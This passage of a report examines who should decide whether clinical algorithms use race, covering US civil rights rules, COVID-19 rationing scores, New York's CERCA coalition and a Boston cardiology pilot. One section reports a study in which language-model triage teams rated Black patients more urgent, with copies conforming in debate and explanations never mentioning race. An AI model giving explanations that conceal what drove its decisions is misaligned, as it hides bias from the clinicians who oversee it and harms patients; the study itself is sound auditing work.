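Section 92.210 has survived its first big legal test, mainly because the challenge targeted other provisions. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. HHS announced that it would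 continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination.

It is harder to tell how vigorously HHS will enforce the rule. Shortly before the new duties began in 2025, the American College of Radiology told its members that HHS's intentions had become less clear. The department's priorities had changed, several online guides to compliance had disappeared, and a major reorganisation was under way. In May 2026 HHS also announced a restructuring of the civil rights office that enforces the rule.

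The transparency rules meant to support section 92.210 are less secure. In January 2024 HHS issued a separate regulation for makers of certified health records software. Those that supply predictive models with the software must tell hospitals about the data behind the models, including whether race is an input, and publish a summary of how they manage the models' risks. In December 2025 HHS proposed removing these requirements for AI. Without them, a hospital would have to ask each vendor for this information, and section 92.210 gives it no power to demand an answer.

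### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law treats both disparate treatment and disparate impact as forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one racial group more than another without a good enough reason. Removing race from a model protects a hospital from a claim of disparate treatment but can expose it to a claim of disparate impact.

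Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a scarce drug and wants to give them to the 100 patients at highest risk, of whom 35 are Black. Its race-blind model misses some of those 35 because many Black patients have illnesses that no doctor has recorded. Black patients get only 20 of the doses and could argue that the model has a disparate impact. The hospital then adds race as an input, which makes the model more accurate, and Black patients get 33 doses. But 13 patients of other races who would have got the drug now don't, and each of them can claim disparate treatment, on the grounds that the hospital would have treated them if they had been Black.

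Greater accuracy may not legally protect a hospital that uses race in its predictions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average and so collect more. The law protected each woman as an individual, and many women die young. The case concerned sex and employment, but the same reasoning poses a problem for the scientist Paul Williams's argument that a predictor of kidney function only needs to be predictive.

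The courts have become stricter about race since then. When the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, it applied the same standard to a public university and to a private one that took federal money. Hospitals take federal money too. A hospital could argue that a diagnosis differs from a university place because nobody loses a diagnosis when someone else gets one. This argument is much stronger for a lung test than for a scarce drug, but the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

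The federal government has meanwhile retreated from enforcing rules against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing the relevant regulations under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 across the government. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations that December. Patients can't easily enforce such regulations themselves, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens may not sue under them. Courts have disagreed about whether section 1557 lets patients sue over disparate impact.

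This leaves hospitals with more legal risk if they keep race in a model than if they delete it. The federal government is unlikely to pursue a hospital that deletes race, even if the model gets worse for Black patients. A hospital that keeps race has to justify the tool under section 92.210 and may face a lawsuit from a patient of another race. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise deletion whatever the statisticians find, yet simply deleting the race term was the least accurate option for Black patients in the kidney study.

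### Scores that counted race

During the COVID-19 pandemic, civil rights law quickly forced changes to state plans for rationing care. HHS investigated complaints that the plans discriminated against older and disabled people, and six states revised theirs, including Utah in August 2020.

The next dispute, in the winter of 2021–22, was about race. Antibody treatments were so scarce that states had to decide who should get them. Utah's health department used a points score that gave two points to anyone who was Hispanic or not White, more than it gave for congestive heart failure. Minnesota's framework also gave two points. New York's health department didn't use points, but told doctors to count non-White race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor because of longstanding inequities.

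State health officials made these choices on clinical and ethical advice, and they had a serious argument. Black, Hispanic and Native American people were dying of COVID-19 at higher rates, and medical records often missed the conditions that put them at risk. But race was a crude proxy for risk. In Utah, a healthy, well-paid Asian surgeon got the two points, while a poor White man with undiagnosed diabetes did not.

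America First Legal, a conservative legal group, threatened to sue Minnesota and Utah, and in January 2022 both states stopped using race to ration treatment. Utah said it would instead place treatments where communities of colour could easily reach them. New York kept its guidance, and courts dismissed the lawsuits against it because the people suing had not fallen ill and been denied treatment. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear one of these cases, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote that any government that rationed treatment by race again should expect prompt review.

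No court ruled on whether the scores were lawful. Two states backed down under the threat of a lawsuit, and a third won without having to defend its reasoning. This should discourage people who want courts to settle these questions.

New Zealand's experience was different because its human rights law allows measures that help disadvantaged groups. In early 2023, public hospitals in Auckland began using an "equity adjustor" to order their waiting lists for surgery. It combined clinical priority with time spent waiting, distance from care, deprivation and ethnicity, and it moved Māori and Pacific patients up the list. Health officials introduced it because these patients had been waiting longer for surgery.

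When the press reported the news that June, some surgeons and the opposition parties National and ACT objected, arguing that hospitals should treat patients by need alone. The Labour prime minister, Chris Hipkins, asked for the score to be examined. National and ACT came to power after the October 2023 election. In 2024, the new government told public bodies to allocate services by need, not race, and the health service moved away from using ethnicity in the score.

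Supporters of the score could reply that ethnicity was a measure of need, since it reflected delays that the clinical ranking ignored. They may have been right, but they had failed to persuade the public. The health service had introduced the score without much open debate, so most voters first heard of it as a scandal. A public consultation might not have saved it, but it would have made officials explain why deprivation, distance and waiting time weren't enough on their own.

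### How US regulators hear the public

Regulators often begin by asking for information. In March 2021 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, published 11 questions about race and clinical algorithms and emailed about 170,000 people and organisations. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023) analysed the 42 replies, roughly one for every 4,000 emails.

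Professional organisations sent 16 of the replies and technology organisations nine. The rest came from seven academic bodies, four government agencies, one insurer or other payer, and five individuals. Patient groups and civil rights groups don't appear as a category. This is a poor sample of opinion, but the replies ran to 485 pages and contained a lot of expertise. Three of the researchers coded the replies line by line, then met to agree on themes.

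The professional groups disagreed sharply about race. One said that using race as a stand-in for biology reinforced a racist belief that Black and brown bodies are different. Another warned that removing it would give patients estimates known to be inaccurate. One group also feared that surgeons whose results looked worse without the race term might avoid minority patients. A society whose members use race-aware models reported that minority patients' access to heart surgery had not fallen in the past decade, and that the gap in outcomes between Black and White patients had narrowed. This doesn't show that the models caused the improvement.

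Several replies suggested that patients knew very little about these tools. An academic who had interviewed women about a risk calculator said that most of them learned only during the interview that it used race. The agency got this useful evidence from an academic, since patients themselves were unlikely to answer a notice in an official journal about a formula they had never heard of. Jain and colleagues conclude that clinicians should discuss algorithms and their biases with patients.

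The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also takes advice in public. Its advisory committees consist mostly of outside experts, usually with a consumer representative and an industry representative. They set aside time for anyone who has asked to speak. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. It set up a committee for digital health, which first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI.

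Pulse oximeters show what this process can do. These devices clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. They more often overestimate oxygen levels in patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and a study that HHS cites found that these errors delayed recognition of Black patients' need for COVID-19 treatment. FDA advisers discussed the problem in public in November 2022 and February 2024. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that recommended testing the devices on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its earlier guidance had asked for at least ten people.

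The meetings put pressure on the agency and gave patients' advocates a place to speak. But the discrepancy had been in the medical literature for decades, and a widely read study had drawn attention to it in 2020. Most AI devices never come before a committee, because a company can usually market one by showing that it is similar to an existing product.

### Europe's approach

European law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data, which an organisation may process only under specific exceptions. This restriction protects people from misuse but makes it harder to test a model for racial bias. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, partly addresses this problem by allowing developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including artificial records, would work. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them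 once the bias is corrected.

The permission is useful only where someone has recorded ethnicity. Many European hospitals don't record it, and the Act doesn't require them to.

The Act also requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using them. They have to identify which groups are likely to be affected and how they might be harmed. This duty covers software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not most AI in medical devices, which the Act classes as high-risk under a different provision. The Act's introductory text suggests involving representatives of the affected groups when appropriate, but a hospital could complete the assessment without talking to any of them.

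The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under a separate Commission proposal, many of the Act's requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

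Britain is still deciding what its rules should be. Its medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on health AI in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. The call drew 761 responses from people who had chosen to answer, so the percentage is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

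The Health Foundation, a British charity, and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. This exercise was smaller but may be more informative, because the participants had several sessions to learn about the subject and argue about it. Accuracy was their top priority, but they also wanted human oversight and thought AI should not lead to worse care for any group. These aims can conflict, for example when the most accurate model overall is worse for a minority, and 78 people are too few to show how the whole country would settle that.

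MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the commission's role as advising the government. The commission recommended that new models start under close supervision and that regulators monitor them for as long as they are in use. It also wants a public database of safety problems and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government has yet to publish its response.

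The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, wants the rules to address race more explicitly. It held a national roundtable in July 2026 and published its paper that September, as the commission's report came out. The Observatory calls for early involvement of patients from diverse communities (*Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026). It also wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory, according to Bone's *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (2026).

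Making principles compulsory is sensible, because voluntary ones have a poor record in this field. But a regulator can't enforce a general commitment to anti-racism. It would need something it could check, such as a test of error rates for each ethnic group, proof that patients had seen the design before the hospital bought the product, or a limit on the gap in error rates between groups, though somebody would still have to choose that limit.

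### Reach, delay and reversal

Laws apply even to hospitals that would never act voluntarily. The eGFR task force could only make recommendations, while the US transplant network could issue orders to every transplant centre. Section 92.210 likewise applies to hospitals that have no interest in racial equity and have never convened a community panel.

Regulators also have to give reasons. HHS published its answers to the main comments on algorithms, including the ones it rejected, so anyone can read and challenge its reasons for not requiring notices to patients. Advocates whose proposals were rejected can use those answers to prepare their next argument. The eGFR task force, by contrast, kept its deliberations confidential.

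But rulemaking is slow. Nearly three years passed between the proposal of section 92.210 and the start of its main duties, about twice as long as the task force took to replace the kidney formula that HHS used as its leading example. When those duties began, the formula had been out of favour for more than three years. HHS asked for "reasonable efforts", which kept the rule from soon becoming obsolete but made it less clear.

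The more serious problem is that a new administration can reverse the rules. HHS issued full versions of the section 1557 regulation in 2016, 2020 and 2024, under three presidents. Supporters of legal rules can fairly say that a government elected to change policy should be able to change it, but that may not reassure a hospital that has to plan for ten years. Minorities have a more fundamental objection, because the majority can vote away rules that protect them. The statute is harder to undo than the regulations, since only Congress can repeal it, but its general ban on discrimination gives a hospital very little guidance on how to build a model.

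Testing and disclosure are probably the safest subjects for law. A statute could require hospitals to measure each model's errors by racial group, publish the results and tell patients when race affects their care. An audit doesn't deny anyone a scarce drug, so such a law would be much less open to a charge of disparate treatment than a score that awards points for race. It would also produce the evidence that courts and voters lacked in the disputes over COVID-19 and surgery. It would depend on hospitals continuing to record race accurately and on a regulator willing to read the results. While federal requirements are narrowing, hospitals will have to do much of this work themselves through local governance, the subject of Runquist's advice to their leaders.

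## The case for decisions by hospitals and local health authorities

A model can't affect a patient until a hospital or clinic starts using it. Hospitals choose which models to buy, know which patients they treat, and can switch a model off the same day without waiting for a task force or a new regulation. People who want hospitals to make the decisions about race start from these facts. Some would also involve local health authorities, such as a city's health department, which can bring rival hospitals together so that patients get the same formula at each one.

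In an earlier draft, *Four Imperatives for Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Healthcare AI* (May 2026), Runquist called health system leaders "the most consequential actors." Runquist later credited them with the most direct leverage, a claim that is easier to defend because, although hospitals can refuse bad models, they still depend on someone having built better ones to buy.

### Giving each decision an owner

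Runquist gives these leaders four instructions on oversight before launch, openness from vendors, clinicians' daily work and the reporting of racial gaps. Runquist acknowledges that existing frameworks already contain the principles, so the article's main addition is to assign specific decisions to specific leadership roles. If nobody in a hospital is responsible for the question of race, the purchasing team may assume that the doctors checked the model, and the doctors may assume that the vendor did.

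Suppose a hospital is buying a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It might apply the four instructions like this:

| Instruction | What the hospital could do | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Govern before you deploy | Decide what the model is for, and which results would end its use | Chief medical officer |
| Demand transparency from vendors | Find out before signing whether race is an input and how the model performs for each racial group | Head of purchasing |
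| Build equity into clinical workflows | Settle who can overrule the model and how staff report a suspicious result | Chief nursing officer |
| Make disparities visible | Publish waiting times and errors by racial group | Head of quality |

The purchase contract matters most here because it can require the vendor to answer the hospital's questions. Section 92.210 requires hospitals to look for race in their tools but doesn't require vendors to answer. Runquist provides sample clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it. Before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale, a hospital should insist on advance notice of every update, the right to run its own tests, and the right to end the contract if the tests go badly.

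Runquist also offers criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a variable, so the approach doesn't always call for deletion. The rule of thumb from Were and colleagues shows how a hospital might use such criteria. A vendor would fail this test if it said that race improves accuracy but couldn't explain what race stands for in the data.

None of the four instructions mentions patients, so a health system could follow them all and still let executives alone decide every question about race. As the article acknowledges, Runquist's evidence is also mostly about bias against Black patients, which leaves leaders with less evidence about other groups.

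Many hospitals don't yet check their AI for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals*, a 2026 review, cites several surveys. In one, 51.4% of hospitals had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 56.9% of the hospitals that had adopted AI assessed it for bias, and 70.7% for accuracy. A third found that only 44% assessed bias locally, although they were using models from their health records vendor. The surveys evidently measured different things, but in each, roughly half the hospitals were not checking for bias.

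Hospitals differ in their ability to test models, partly because of money. A large teaching hospital can hire a data scientist to do it, while a small hospital may have only three IT staff. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for safety-net systems, which treat patients whether or not they can pay. These hospitals could also pool their efforts, as several in New York have done.

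### New York's coalition

In 2021 New York City's health department founded the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA), around the time the city's Board of Health declared racism a public health crisis. The department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) covers the coalition's first two years, from November 2021 to November 2023.

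Officials approached the leaders of each health system and asked for a signed pledge naming the formulas they would change. Eleven systems joined at first. Two left because they couldn't keep up with the meetings and paperwork, and another joined in the second year, leaving ten. The ten included the city's public hospital system and some of its largest private ones. Six were safety-net systems, which the department had recruited because they treat many of the patients whom race-based formulas affect most.

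The coalition targeted the kidney formula, the lung equations and the birth calculator. Each member health system promised to end race adjustment in at least one of these, measure the effect on patients, and reach out to people whose care the old formula might have delayed. The systems formed 16 teams of executives and clinical leaders, one for each formula that a system took on.

| Formula | Teams | Position in November 2023 |
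|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (eGFR) | 6 | All six systems had adopted a race-free formula |
| Lung function | 3 | One system had switched in at least one hospital, and two planned to |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | 7 | None used the old calculator. Three had built the new one into their records software, two discouraged its use, and two rarely used it |

All six switched to the new kidney formula, but the national task force had recommended it two months before the coalition first met, so some would surely have switched anyway. The health department can more plausibly claim to have sped up the switch, since members said that its backing helped them win over their own executives and that hearing about other hospitals' progress made them competitive.

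The birth calculator is a better example of what local people can add. Leaders at two health systems thought the new version was still biased because it included body mass index and high blood pressure, so they discouraged doctors from using it. The group then turned to how doctors and midwives counsel women, which may matter more than any calculator. A national body could easily have stopped after replacing the formula. But women in the same city now faced different practices at different hospitals, and at NewYork-Presbyterian nearly a quarter of staff who answered a survey didn't know the calculator had dropped race.

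The lung teams' experience shows that hospitals can be reluctant to use the power they have. Two of the three hesitated to switch until the American Thoracic Society recommended it, and other systems avoided the lung equations altogether for the same reason. So the coalition lobbied the society through meetings and an open letter signed by health department leaders, coalition members and clinical leaders from around the country. When the society endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023, the two hesitant systems began planning the switch at once.

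The health department counts this as a success for the coalition. The letter may well have helped, although the society had been reviewing the question since its 2021 workshop. These hospitals were free to change their equations, but they put their effort into persuading a national body to recommend the change first. This weakens the case that local leaders can replace expert committees.

Switching also meant replacing older spirometers, a large expense for safety-net hospitals, and many hospitals were short of staff after the pandemic. One participant pointed out that doctors whose pay depends on how many patients they treat lose income when they work on health equity, so that work becomes the lowest priority.

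### When the patients came in

The coalition had 78 members, all leaders or clinicians from the health systems, and about 14 attended a typical meeting. The health department asked the teams for a work plan and an evaluation plan in the first year, but didn't ask for a plan to engage patients until the second. By the end, 13 of the 16 teams had filed an evaluation plan and 11 had filed a work plan, but only seven had filed a plan to engage patients.

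In late 2023 most of the coalition's members were still working out how to involve patients. Community advisory boards followed, but too late to influence the first round of decisions, because the New York hospitals had already chosen their formulas and mostly stopped using the old ones. The evaluation recommends that similar coalitions recruit patients as members.

About two-thirds of the members who answered a survey wanted help with engaging patients. Kidney doctors had to tell patients that their kidneys were weaker than they had thought, and also explain why a worse score could be good news. One patient refused to accept that a lower score could be better, and her doctor needed a couple of visits to persuade her.

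The health department lists her case among the barriers to educating patients. She may have misunderstood, but she also had a point, since a lower eGFR can lead to a smaller dose of a drug she needs, and nobody had asked her about the change before it appeared in her results. Patients involved earlier could have warned the hospitals to expect this conversation and helped write the explanation.

Few of the coalition's members could say whether patients were healthier. SUNY Downstate, one of the safety-net systems, recalculated old results and found that the new kidney formula put a notable share of its African American patients in a more severe stage of disease. That shift follows from the formula's arithmetic and doesn't show that anyone got better care. Two systems reported fewer caesareans overall since they began their work on birth, but without a comparison group, no one can tell whether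 the coalition caused the drop. The coalition has since raised more than $3 million to help safety-net hospitals study the effects.

The city was evaluating its own programme, and fewer than 30 people answered the survey questions for which it reports totals. It also started from the view that making medical decisions based on race is "unjust and scientifically unsound". Hospitals had pledged to remove race by the time of the first meeting, and one that believed a race term helped its patients had little reason to join. CERCA is therefore decent evidence that a health department can help hospitals carry out a decision they have already made, but much weaker evidence of how well they would decide if the question were open.

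### A Boston hospital that added race

Michelle Morse, who signed the New York evaluation as the city's acting health commissioner, had earlier worked on a project in Boston that deliberately brought race into a hospital's decisions. The two projects are consistent, because CERCA objected to using race as a stand-in for biology, while the Boston doctors used it to identify patients whom their hospital had been treating worse.

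Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital looked back at emergency patients with heart failure, some of whom went to the cardiology service and others to general medicine. Cardiology patients were less likely to die or need readmission. According to a trial registration on the site of Veeva, a software company, the odds of a cardiology admission were 32% lower for Black patients than for comparable White patients, and 48% lower for Latino patients. If half of the White patients were admitted to cardiology, about 40% of similar Black patients and 34% of similar Latino patients would be.

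This gap came from doctors' choices about individual patients, not from a formula. In *Heart Failure Admission Service Triage (H-FAST) Study*, Cleveland Manchanda, Marsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed emergency staff about possible causes and pointed to racial differences in how strongly staff thought patients had spoken up for themselves.

Leaders in general medicine, cardiology and emergency medicine worked together on a remedy, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Spurs Action for Equitable Heart Failure Care*. In the pilot, if a doctor chose general medicine for a patient of colour with heart failure, the records software displayed an advisory that the patient was "from a racial or ethnic group with historically inequitable access" to cardiology, according to Our Time Press, a Brooklyn newspaper. The hospital's statement, *Addressing Disparities in Heart Failure Admissions*,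 presented the pilot as part of a wider campaign against racism.

After Morse and her colleague Bram Wispelwey set out the plan in the magazine Boston Review in 2021, critics accused the hospital of favouring some patients because of their race. In January 2022, neo-Nazis demonstrated outside the hospital against the two doctors' work.

A more serious objection than any the demonstrators raised is that specialist beds are limited, so a bed that goes to one patient because of an advisory isn't available to the next. This exposes the hospital to the same charge of disparate treatment as the states that counted race when they rationed COVID-19 drugs. The hospital's parent organisation, Mass General Brigham, reports that 13 of the patients whom the pilot redirected to cardiology accepted a transfer to a community hospital with a cardiologist on call. The transfers suggest that space was tight,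 though the organisation reports no sign that the patients' care suffered.

The hospital could have shown the advisory for every heart failure patient bound for general medicine. That would have reached the same Black and Latino patients, as well as women and people over 75, whose odds of a cardiology admission were 25% and 42% lower. The Boston doctors could reply that busy staff learn to ignore an alert shown for everyone, and that such an alert might have filled the extra beds without narrowing the racial gap. Comparing the two versions would have been worthwhile.

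The pilot's designers also helped to evaluate it, and the hospital paid, so an outsider should check the results. But the designers found an inequality in their own records, traced it to a particular decision, and showed doctors the remedy on screen as they made that decision, all of which a distant regulator would have struggled to do. Staff could also see how race was being used and argue about it.

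### When nobody chose to use race

A general-purpose language model has no race term for a hospital to keep or delete, but its input can include a patient's race. A doctor's note may well begin by describing the patient as a 54-year-old Black woman with chest pain. The duty in section 92.210 to look for tools that use race as an input fits a calculator much better than a language model.

*Context is all you need*, a 2026 paper on bias in clinical AI, explains why such bias is hard to remove. Language models are useful in medicine because they take account of details anywhere in a note, including race. They learn associations with race from more text than anyone could check line by line. Some of these associations are legitimate. In a patient with sudden chest illness, Black ancestry makes sickle cell disease more likely, so a model should suggest testing for it. But a model that applies a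 higher threshold for treating a Black patient's pain is repeating a false belief that some doctors hold. Both appear in a test as sensitivity to race, and the test alone can't show which is legitimate.

Some developers now combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses each case, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such teams also correct racial bias. It used several versions of 120 real emergency cases, identical except for the patient's stated race. The models rated each patient's urgency on a standard five-level scale.

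The researchers built 20 teams, each made of five copies of one model, using five models and four ways for the copies to share their answers. In every team, the copies answered separately, debated for two rounds and then produced a joint decision. Each team went through the cases three times, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the Black versions of the cases got more urgent care on average than the White versions, and in the other three there was no difference.

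The gaps were small. Averaged over three runs, each team's gap was between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving two to eight patients out of 120 up one level. But almost every run leaned in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance. The single models already had this tendency, and discussion didn't remove it. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a full level more urgent than the White version. The other two had rated both versions the same, but changed their ratings to match in the first round of debate, and the team stayed unanimous.

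Telling the team to be fair when it made its final decision hardly changed the gap. Removing every mention of race at that stage also had little effect, because the copies' earlier ratings already reflected race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. In an extra test, the researchers read 1,983 explanations the copies wrote for cases where the Black and White versions ended up at different levels, and none mentioned race.

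The models tested were research systems, not hospital products, and the cases came from one emergency department. The models matched the urgency level in the patient's record less than half the time, so their ordinary errors were far larger than the racial gap. Stronger models may behave differently. But hospitals are buying similar tools, and few would think to check for such a gap.

### Who could have caught it

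The usual audit compares a model's error rates across racial groups. It would have passed all 20 teams, because Wang and colleagues found almost the same accuracy for the Black and White versions. Most of the models tended to underrate urgency, so rating some Black patients as more urgent brought their ratings slightly closer to the recorded ones.

A nurse using the system and the patient would both see a single plausible rating. A community advisory board could review a hundred decisions without noticing the gap, because each patient has only one stated race. The company that made the underlying model could test the model by itself, but the size of the gap also depended on how copies of the model shared their answers, and no arrangement worked best for every model.

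That leaves whoever assembles or runs the finished system, usually the vendor and the hospital. Either could repeat the experiment by taking old cases, changing the stated race, running every version through the whole system and comparing the decisions. A hospital wouldn't need the vendor's training data. It wouldn't need accurate race records either, because it would write the race into the notes itself. It would need the vendor's permission to run the test, which is a good reason to include the right to test in the contract.

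A hospital that finds a gap has the option of removing demographic details from the case. Wang and colleagues did this from the start for every copy of the model, which removed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. This seems sensible for triage. It is riskier for diagnosis, where a doctor may want the model to consider sickle cell disease, and it won't help if a name or neighbourhood gives the model the same information.

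A hospital can also withdraw the model. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, reports one commentator's argument that health systems should treat bias like contamination and pull the tool immediately. This is right when a model is clearly hurting people, but it is too simple as a general rule. Staff would then make the decisions again, and in Boston staff had been sending Black and Latino patients to the wrong service. A hospital should compare the model's gap with the gap it would have without the model.

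Someone might also defend the extra urgency for Black patients as a rough correction for past neglect, much like the Boston advisory. Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that emergency care is limited and should go to patients according to need. The Boston comparison strengthens their case, because the doctors there had measured a shortfall and told their colleagues what they were doing about it. Nobody had measured a shortfall or chosen a remedy with the language models, and a hospital could have been favouring one group for years without knowing.

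Small hospitals are unlikely to run such tests on their own. A city health department could write a shared set of test cases and lend these hospitals staff, much as New York's provided templates and advice for the three formulas. Each hospital would still have to run the cases through its own system and decide whether six patients in 120 is too many.

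## Whether using race is a technical question or a choice of values

The proposals for who should decide about race rest partly on different views of what kind of decision it is. If data can show whether a model should use race, experts can settle the matter and everyone else can check their analysis. But if the answer also depends on what people value, patients and voters have a claim to take part, and better statistics can't substitute for their participation.

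### The argument from accuracy

The most rigorous case for treating the use of race as a technical question comes from economics. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, imagines a doctor who wants the best result for each patient. She groups patients by everything she knows about them, including race, estimates each group's risk, and gives each group the care that works best for it on average. If she stops using race, some groups merge, and everyone in a merged group gets the same care. Nothing changes if that care was already best for all of them. Otherwise, some patients get worse care than before, because they miss a treatment they needed or get one they didn't. In this example, ignoring race can therefore never help patients, and it hurts them whenever race would have changed a decision.

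Like Williams on the kidney formula, Manski argues that a variable only needs to predict disease, not cause it. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sister had breast cancer without knowing how much of the link comes from shared genes or shared surroundings. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, which Manski wrote with John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani, makes the same argument for using race, even when race is imperfectly measured.

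Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, modelled the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Black participants had more colorectal cancer than White participants, but were less likely to report a relative with the disease and more likely not to know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 80% for White participants and hardly at all for Black participants.

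The race-blind model had to give the family history answer the same weight for everyone, while the race-aware model could weigh it differently by race. As a result, the race-blind model underestimated the risk for Black participants. Black people made up 66.1% of the half of participants it ranked as higher risk, compared with 74.4% for the race-aware model. If a clinic screened only the higher-risk half, removing race from the model would mean screening fewer Black patients. Improving family history records would be a better remedy, but until that happens doctors have to use the records they have.

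The race-aware model was still not much better than the race-blind model at picking out who would get cancer. For Black participants, it scored 0.611 and the race-blind model scored 0.608, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (Basu, 2023) argues that whether a model should include race depends on what the model is for. Basu starts from equality of opportunity, the principle that people shouldn't do worse because of circumstances outside their control. If a model predicts how long patients with kidney failure will survive, in order to find those who most need help, including race helps because it reflects hardships that the data leave out. If a model instead predicts how long patients would live after a transplant, in order to give kidneys to those who would live longest, including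 race can count the same hardships against the patients who faced them.

Basu tested these ideas in simulations, which showed that leaving race out of diagnostic models would also increase inequity. But the simulations can't show that equality of opportunity is the right standard, and Basu says it remains an open question how to choose between approaches to fairness. According to Basu, a purely utilitarian approach would always include race if it improved accuracy.

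### What the critics dispute

Manski's argument depends on conditions that often don't hold in practice. The doctor's risk estimates must be accurate, treating one patient must not take anything away from another, and the use of race itself must not harm patients.

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, mainly challenge the assumption that race-adjusted tools are accurate. They accept that developers had a defensible reason to use race, since it often correlated with the outcome, but object that developers added it without finding out what it stood for. For example, an American Heart Association score for the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure adds three points for any patient who isn't Black, with no reason given. Hospitals that use the score to allocate care could direct care away from Black patients.

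Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, suggest that the pattern may have arisen because Black patients in the original data had unusually good access to care, and so were healthier than other Black patients with heart failure. If so, the score could underestimate the danger to Black patients at a safety-net hospital.

Manski is right that a correlation is enough to make predictions about patients like those in the data. Causes still matter, because whether the correlation will hold at another hospital, or in ten years, depends on what produced it. That is still a factual question, but statisticians may need help answering it from clinicians and from people who know how patients reach the hospital.

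Sometimes the facts settle whether a tool should use race. A score for kidney stones gave patients who weren't Black three extra points out of a possible 13, but race didn't predict stones at all in an outside test. Horsfall and colleagues report that adding race to the birth calculator had no meaningful benefit in tests in the United States, Canada and Sweden. Accuracy is therefore no reason to keep race in either tool.

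The birth calculator also shows that developers choose among the factors that predict an outcome. According to Vyas and colleagues, marital status and type of insurance also correlated with vaginal birth in the original study, but the developers left them out and kept race. They may have had good reasons, but predictive power alone doesn't explain the choice.

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts makes a related criticism in the National Academies' *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity*. She asks whether a tool contains a false understanding of race, whatever its makers intended. Pulse oximeters, for instance, are biased by skin colour, which varies within every racial group. Correcting their readings by race would give the wrong result for a light-skinned Black patient and might stop engineers from fixing the sensor.

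Often there isn't enough evidence to say whether including race improves a tool. The US version of FRAX, a calculator for the risk of broken bones, multiplies a Black woman's result by 0.43. If a White woman's risk of a hip fracture is 6%, a Black woman with the same answers gets 2.6%, which is below the 3% at which guidelines recommend treatment. TechTarget's *Reassessing the use of race in clinical algorithms* reports that a task force looked for studies of how well FRAX works in diverse groups and found only two that met its criteria, one of them in mostly White patients.

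Until better studies exist, somebody has to choose a default. Manski wants those who would remove race to show that the social benefit outweighs the harm to care. Vyas and colleagues, writing about the kidney formula, say that doctors should favour practices that may reduce inequities over ones that may worsen them while the cause of a racial difference is uncertain. Choosing between these defaults is a value judgement about which mistake seems worse. Manski's default is reasonable for a race term that has passed outside tests, but poor for one that has been tested as little as the term in FRAX.

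### How much patients gain

Until recently, both sides argued mostly about accuracy. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) asked how much better off patients would be if models used race. They averaged race out of the predictions of three established race-aware models. They then counted how many people would get a different recommendation about taking a preventive drug or having a scan, and estimated what the difference was worth.

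In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of correctly treating or screening one person who has or would develop the disease.

| Disease | People who get the same recommendation either way | Benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
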